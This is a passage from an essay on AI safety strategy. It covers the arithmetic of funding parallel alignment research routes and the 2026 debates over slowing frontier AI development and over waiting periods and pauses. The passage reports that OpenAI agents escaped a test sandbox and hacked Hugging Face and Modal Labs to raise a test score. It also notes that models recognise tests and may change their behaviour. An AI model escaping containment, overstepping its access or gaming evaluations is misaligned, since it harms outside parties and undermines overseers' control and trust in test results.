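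The result depends on prototypes being cheap. A second prototype saves an average of $12 million and 7.2 months, so if each month of delay costs $1 million, it is worth building only if it costs less than $19.2 million. This is why Nelson wanted sponsors to start several routes while they were cheap and drop some as evidence began to show which were better. DuPont's search for nylon followed this pattern. In 1934 its chemists made 81 compounds and took five into further experiments.

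Scherer objects that Nelson left out the plan in the last row, in which the air force builds a second prototype only if the first proves difficult, and a third only if the second does too. This plan takes the longest but costs the least, and it is the best in the table whenever a month's delay costs less than about $500,000. It is even more attractive if people learn something from each attempt that helps with the next. The case for running routes in parallel therefore depends on urgency as well as ignorance. Nelson himself thought that when time matters less, people should do more background research before they start development.

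The Manhattan Project kept developing competing routes to a bomb long after they had become expensive. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $500 million, nearly a quarter of the project's $2.2 billion. But the evidence did not yet show which route was best, and the project's leaders thought delay could be disastrous. RAND's summary of Nelson's work says it may even be worth developing several systems completely before choosing one.

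### The arithmetic of spreading effort

The air force in Nelson's example always gets its fighter in the end. In AI safety every route might fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds matters more. Suppose each fully funded route has a 30% chance of success, a number invented for illustration. If three such routes are independent, they all fail with probability 0.7³, so the chance that at least one works is about 66%.

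Research routes are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some shared flaw sinks all three, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance. Each route taken alone still has a 30% chance, but together they give only

0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) = 52.5%.

So far, each route has had a full budget. If the three have to share one budget, each might have only a 12% chance.

| Plan | Chance for each route | Chance that at least one works |
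|---|---|---|
| One route | 30% | 30% |
| Three fully funded routes, independent | 30% | 66% |
| Three fully funded routes, possible shared flaw | 30% | 52.5% |
| Three routes on one budget, independent | 12% | 32% |
| Three routes on one budget, possible shared flaw | 12% | 29% |

Splitting a fixed budget therefore barely helps if the routes are independent, and slightly hurts if they may share a flaw. If a third of the money bought exactly a third of the chance, three independent routes would have 10% each and 27% together, compared with 30% for one fully funded route. Splitting helps only when the first part of a route's budget achieves more than the rest. This is often true of early research, when a small team can discover that an idea doesn't work.

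A shared flaw also limits what more money can do. If there is a 40% chance of such a flaw, adding routes that share it can never raise the overall chance of success above 60%. If a sponsor with three fully funded routes replaces one of them with a route that also has a 30% chance but doesn't share the flaw, the overall chance rises from 52.5% to 61.5%. Even a replacement with only a 15% chance raises it slightly, to about 53%. A route that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be worth funding if it would fail for different reasons from the others.

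Projects that are unlikely to succeed require many more attempts. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance, and the sponsor wants a 95% chance that at least one works. The cheapest schedule over six periods allows for 60 projects, rising from 6 in the first period to 17 in the last. More are scheduled later because an early success would make the rest unnecessary.

### How alignment researchers divide their effort

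Alignment research is small by comparison. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures may miss many people. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, cites an estimate of several thousand that includes researchers at universities and major laboratories.

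The work appears varied. Apart from a miscellaneous category, the areas with the most organisations on the same reference page are language model safety, interpretability and alignment research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links into a map of research directions, although its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. Its section on testing models lists 34 papers on measuring capabilities and propensities, 13 on autonomy, 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on progress towards general intelligence.

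Counts of papers and organisations don't show how much money or computing power each direction receives, and one team at a large company may use more than dozens of small groups do. They also don't show whether the directions would fail together. Most tests of what a model can or will do rely on it behaving much as it would in real use. Models increasingly recognise tests, and if they change their behaviour when they do, dozens of separate studies could be wrong for the same reason.

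Many research directions also depend on features of today's language models. Monitoring a chain of thought requires readable reasoning, and a linear probe requires labelled examples of the problem. The two methods would therefore fail for partly different reasons, so they work better together than two kinds of chain-of-thought monitor would. Formal verification and Bengio's Scientist AI depend on different assumptions again. By the arithmetic above, this is a reason to fund them even if you think each is less likely to succeed than mainstream research.

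### The case for concentration

The strongest reason to concentrate is that there are so few researchers. If 600 people split up among 60 long shots, as in Scherer's example, each project would have ten. In the spring of 1945 the electromagnetic plant alone needed almost 22,000 workers. Most of them were not scientists, but it can take that many people to turn a promising method into a working one.

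Computing power is a similar constraint. Researchers have tested early training mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones, partly because each pretraining run is expensive. A funder who splits a budget among ten ideas may be able to test them only on models too small to give conclusive results. Spending it on one large experiment might show whether the best idea works at the scale where people need it.

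Some methods produce nothing useful until they are built at full scale. In 1942 Conant supported electromagnetic separation partly because he knew that gaseous diffusion could not supply any enriched uranium until its whole plant was running. Half the funding for such a method may produce almost none of the benefit, so a sponsor should either fund it fully or leave it out.

An ambitious project doesn't always need several routes, either. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, contrast the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US Navy's programme for submarine-launched missiles, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. They attribute the difference in strategy to the structure of the knowledge that each project started with. Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, and some experiments in which post-training had unexpected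 effects, make it hard to believe that researchers understand language models well enough for alignment to be more like Polaris.

AI agents like those that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic cost far less than human researchers, so a small team could use them to try hundreds of training methods before choosing a few to test on large models. But agents that run on copies of one model may overlook the same things, so people would still have to look for ideas that the agents were unlikely to propose. They would also still have to pay for the large experiments.

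### One customer, a clear test and a large budget

The Manhattan Project had one customer, the US government, and Groves and Oppenheimer could see all the routes and move people between them. Lenfle considers powerful central management essential to pursuing several routes at once. Alignment researchers work for competing companies, universities and non-profits, and nobody can order a team at OpenAI to help a team at Anthropic whose method is doing better. Having many independent buyers doesn't guarantee variety either. After the war, electricity companies mostly bought the reactor design the Navy had already developed.

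The project also had clear tests. Chemists could measure how much uranium-235 each plant produced, and everyone at the New Mexico test could see whether the bomb worked. The calculations above likewise depend on people being able to recognise a success. Suppose three alignment routes each produce a plausible method with a 30% chance of being sound, and nobody can tell which methods are sound. If developers pick one at random, it still has a 30% chance of being sound, however many routes they funded. Better ways to test alignment methods are therefore very valuable to anyone who wants to fund several routes.

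Developers could avoid part of this problem by using several methods together, much as Groves ran uranium through three plants. A dangerous model might then have to get past a chain-of-thought monitor, a linear probe and a limit on what it can access. This works best if the methods fail for different reasons and don't interfere with one another. Combining methods would be less useful for a decision that can't be split into layers, such as what goal to give a system that will later act without supervision.

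Money also constrained Groves much less. He treated time as more valuable than money, and President Roosevelt's support usually let him build two plants when he was unsure which would work. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, reportedly received far less computing power than the company had promised.

The deadline that justified all this spending turned out to be largely imaginary. Gosling writes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, although the Allies did not learn this until 1944. Running several routes at once helped the project meet its deadline but gave no evidence about whether the deadline was real. If AI developers have more time than they fear, or can agree to take more, they can try some routes one after another, learning from each failure which route to try next.

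## Proposals to slow development or to prepare without committing

Trying AI designs one after another takes time, and during 2026 people inside and outside the leading companies proposed several ways to gain more time. Some wanted developers to slow down or stop immediately, while others wanted governments to build the means to act later. Neither approach relies on the third premise, that people know enough now to choose well.

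### The Hugging Face break-in and the staff letter

The attack on Hugging Face in July gave these proposals much of their urgency. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to strengthen its defences.

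On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki, Leike and Nanda. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. The signatories warned that AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

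Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many senior people signed this limited request, though most of their colleagues did not. According to one count that Mowshowitz quotes, which takes company sizes from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

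Soares, now MIRI's president, thought the statement was too mild. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, officials would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would help against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but defended the vague wording because it allowed people who disagree about the size of the risk to sign. But the signatories left open what would count as a reason to slow down.

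The companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A fine of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice only if inspectors caught offenders more than half the time. Any agreement to slow down therefore needs a reliable way to check what companies are doing.

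### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan that starts with checking, and gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

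He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments, since some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

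The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023. Amodei thought this made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it to work on alignment.

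Whether that is long enough depends on how much of the research people must do in sequence. In the earlier example of ten one-year steps and an eight-year deadline, they would need at least two more years.

Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, supported the essay too. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent an accident like the one in July, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

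### Calls to stop

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 3 October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that AI development should be paused now. He put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. He chose that number because experts still disagree about several basic questions, and he doesn't expect them to settle these until it is too late to change course.

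This is a severe form of the Collingridge dilemma, and Irving would rather stop development than guess at a design. But a pause helps people choose a design only if they learn something during it. If experts can settle their disagreements only by studying more capable systems, they will learn little during a pause. Amodei's claim that today's models can teach researchers a great deal therefore also matters to Irving's case.

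Miotti (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for an international AI monopoly, wants governments to ban superintelligence now and not wait for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Somebody would still have to decide when those conditions were met, and inspectors would need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply to a system before it was finished.

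Developers could instead agree to pause only when tests reveal a danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal of this kind, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A rule like this would barely restrict developers while models are safe, but it relies on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

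Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, made a longer case for slowing down. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists for 9 to 11 November. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he sees a high risk of AI systems taking control within three years. He said the odds would be roughly even if companies developed AI as fast as possible. He expects the risk to be much lower because he doesn't think they will go that fast, but he still considers it exceptionally high.

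Christiano stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. His estimate of even odds is consistent with these figures because it assumes the fastest possible development, but a headline that omits this condition makes his estimate sound much higher than it is.

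Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say, in a summary of the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that people should probably slow AI development now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow it more sharply later. Christiano therefore sees a slowdown partly as a way to keep an option open. He does not expect progress to slow by itself in time. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "really no evidence" that it will in the next four years.

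### What had changed by December

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks.

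Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). But it kept releasing models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI had also taken steps to slow development but kept releasing frontier models.

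Both companies were letting in outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This weakens the one step in Amodei's plan that companies can take without anyone else's agreement.

Anthropic has also begun testing a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security research if Anthropic has found it safe to use internally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says the wait could become longer. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with much greater capabilities and lets a regulator extend it.

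The purpose of a waiting period is to stop AI systems from building their successors faster and faster. Suppose a new generation takes 120 days to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The waiting period's effect then grows with each generation, because it doesn't shrink along with the building time.

| Wait between generations | Time to build ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
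| 14 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

The table assumes that capabilities research stops during each wait. In practice a company could continue with its older models, so it would lose less time. It might also make many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the rule.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would combine the waiting period with required risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the power to block models that don't meet safety standards. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the risk reports and tests would constrain companies much. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept a separate one that it treats as its real policy. A company could therefore comply with a badly written law without changing much.

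The US government had done less than Amodei wanted. It had agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and as Lotz notes, states had so far led on regulation. In a statement dated 4 September and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said coordinated efforts by companies to slow frontier AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

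### Radical optionality

Governments can also prepare to regulate AI before they know what the rules should be. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose doing this on a large scale, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. They are mainly concerned with transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their proposal has five assumptions:

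- There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments manage it sensibly.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- Governments will eventually have to govern it to some degree, because it has both civilian and military uses.
- Governments need a long time to build the ability to govern it well, so if they wait for certainty they may run out of time.

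Winter and Bullock propose that governments require companies to report on their most advanced systems and protect employees who reveal dangers. Governments would also learn to test models before release, and share information about risks with close allies. Regulators could update legal definitions faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. Companies would get detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

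The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Suppose a government needs three years to recruit and train people who can test advanced AI, and clear evidence of danger appears only a year before it is too late to act. If the government waits for the evidence, it will be ready two years late. If it starts now, it may waste some money, but it can use the same people for many different risks. Amodei makes a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing slow institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

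Some people who want a ban would reject the second assumption but could still support the measures. Winter and Bullock argue that optimists and pessimists should both want a government that understands AI, even if they would use its powers differently.

A government that can act may still decide not to, though. Better information would not have obliged Trump to accept a slowdown. The claim that companies would barely notice the cost is also optimistic, since even companies that volunteered to admit evaluators have found full access expensive. And preparation alone does not preserve a government's options, which will shrink if developers release a dangerous model's weights while the government is still hiring experts.

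### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple calculation shows when waiting is better than committing. Suppose a design for AI is worth 100 if it turns out to be right and costs 60 if it turns out to be wrong, and people now think the two are equally likely. Committing today is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20.

If they wait until they know whether the design is right, they will adopt it only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 if the window stays open, and nothing if it closes first. If the probability that it closes first is *p*, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 20 as long as *p* is below 60%.

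But a closed window may be worse than nothing, for example if a company has meanwhile entrenched a dangerous design. If closing also costs 40, waiting is worth

50 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 50 − 90*p*,

and it beats committing only if *p* is below one third.

| Chance that the window closes | Commit now | Wait, if closing costs nothing | Wait, if closing costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 45 | 41 |
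| 30% | 20 | 35 | 23 |
| 50% | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 70% | 20 | 15 | −13 |

Slowing development can make waiting better than committing by lowering *p*. If people need three years to learn whether the design is right, and the window has a 20% chance of closing each year, it has about a 49% chance of closing before they know. If that would mean a loss of 40, waiting is worth only about 6, so they should commit. If a slowdown halves the yearly chance to 10%, the total chance falls to about 27% and waiting is worth about 26. Waiting is then better if the slowdown itself causes a loss of less than about 6.

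This works only if people keep learning at the same speed. If the slowdown also doubles the time they need to learn, from three years to six, the chance that the window closes rises back to about 47%, and waiting is worth only about 8. A slowdown should therefore hold back capabilities much more than safety research. Anthropic's waiting period does this by letting staff study a new model before they use it to build a better one.

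The learning also has to be reliable. If research judges the design correctly only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 34 if the window stays open, and *p* has to be below about 19% when a closed window means a loss of 40. If the research is right less than 62.5% of the time, people should adopt the design even after a negative verdict, so waiting for the verdict is pointless.

The original odds matter just as much. If people already thought the design had an 80% chance of being right, committing would be worth 68. Waiting for certainty would then be better than committing only if *p* were below about 15%, even if closing did no harm. This is why advocates of early commitment need the third premise.

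Committing also becomes more attractive if people can reverse it with little loss. With even odds and a loss of only 10 for a wrong choice, committing is worth 45, and waiting is better only if *p* is below 10%. An easily reversed early choice may therefore be reasonable where a permanent one is not.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The calculation so far leaves out what people lose while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient might die during the operation, but would probably die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

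He assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 more years with superintelligence, it would fall to 33%.

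Bostrom allows that developers may sometimes do better to delay a launch, because waiting may make superintelligence safer. A life expectancy of 40 more years corresponds roughly to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20% and halves every two years as research advances. The next table shows the share of people alive today who would live until the launch and survive it.

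| Delay | Risk at launch | People alive today who survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| 2 years | 10% | 85.6% |
| 3 years | 7.1% | 86.1% |
| 4 years | 5% | 85.9% |
| 10 years | 0.6% | 77.1% |

With these numbers, the best delay is about three years. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is also usually under ten years, and it is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting. Giving less weight to years in the distant future generally favours a longer delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today.

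Bostrom argues against long pauses, but his model is compatible with Amodei's extra year or two. It counts against an open-ended ban unless the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces that risk. However, Bostrom considers only people alive today. Extinction is a greater loss if future generations also count, and he acknowledges that even a very long delay can then be worthwhile.

He also suggests that it would often be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A developer could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like. But this is safe only if the system can't do serious harm during the pause, and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during a test.

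### Competition with China

Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants to limit China's access to advanced chips and stop other companies from copying American models through unauthorised distillation.

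A country that slows alone can gain no more time than its lead. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese companies and slow to three-quarters of their speed. Their lead shrinks by three months each year, so Chinese companies catch up after three years. By then the Americans have taken 36 months to make 27 months of progress, which gives them an extra nine months, the same as their original lead. Slowing more gently would make the lead last longer but would not increase the total time gained. Gaining an extra year or two therefore requires a lead at least that long, slower rivals, or an agreement with China.

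The example assumes that Chinese companies keep up their pace whatever Americans do. If they learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown will slow them too, and the lead will last longer. Chip restrictions could have the same effect, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". He also quotes Trump, who refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins".

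The objection would be much weaker if both governments took part. In June Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic said the leading laboratories would have to join and credibly show that they had complied. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China and how much on the benefits he expects from AI.

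### Doubts about the emergency

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that AI calls for exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that it will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners were slow to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in turning better AI models into useful products and in getting those products widely adopted. During that time people can develop ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

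They oppose attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted developers, because these would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They prefer to make society more resilient, for instance through stronger cyber defences and better reporting of AI failures. Winter and Bullock want some of the same things, but they take the possibility of a sudden transformation much more seriously.

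Slow adoption gives people time to prevent many kinds of harm, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before customers had adopted the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that containing agents is an ordinary security problem and that OpenAI should have done it better. Their view is harder to defend if agents become able to cause a disaster the first time containment fails.

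Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have persuaded the public to treat them as the main experts on AI, and that frightening predictions help advertise how powerful their products are. This is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts from people with a financial interest in AI, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. Outsiders can't easily check them because companies hold much of the relevant data, a problem Christiano complained about in his lectures.

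Progress also may not be speeding up at all. Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that AI is improving more slowly on real research than on benchmarks. Christiano pointed to a test based on freelance jobs that take about ten hours, where the share AI completed acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. The jobs are more realistic than most benchmarks, but one year of rapid gains could come from models passing a threshold of basic competence. Christiano put the odds of sustained acceleration at only about two in three, and said the data behind this estimate deserved low confidence.

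If progress is slower than he fears, a deliberate slowdown and an early commitment to a design are both less urgent. Suppose the window has only a 5% chance of closing each year. In the earlier example, where people need three years to learn which design is right and closing means a loss of 40, waiting would be worth about 37 without any slowdown, compared with 20 for committing now.
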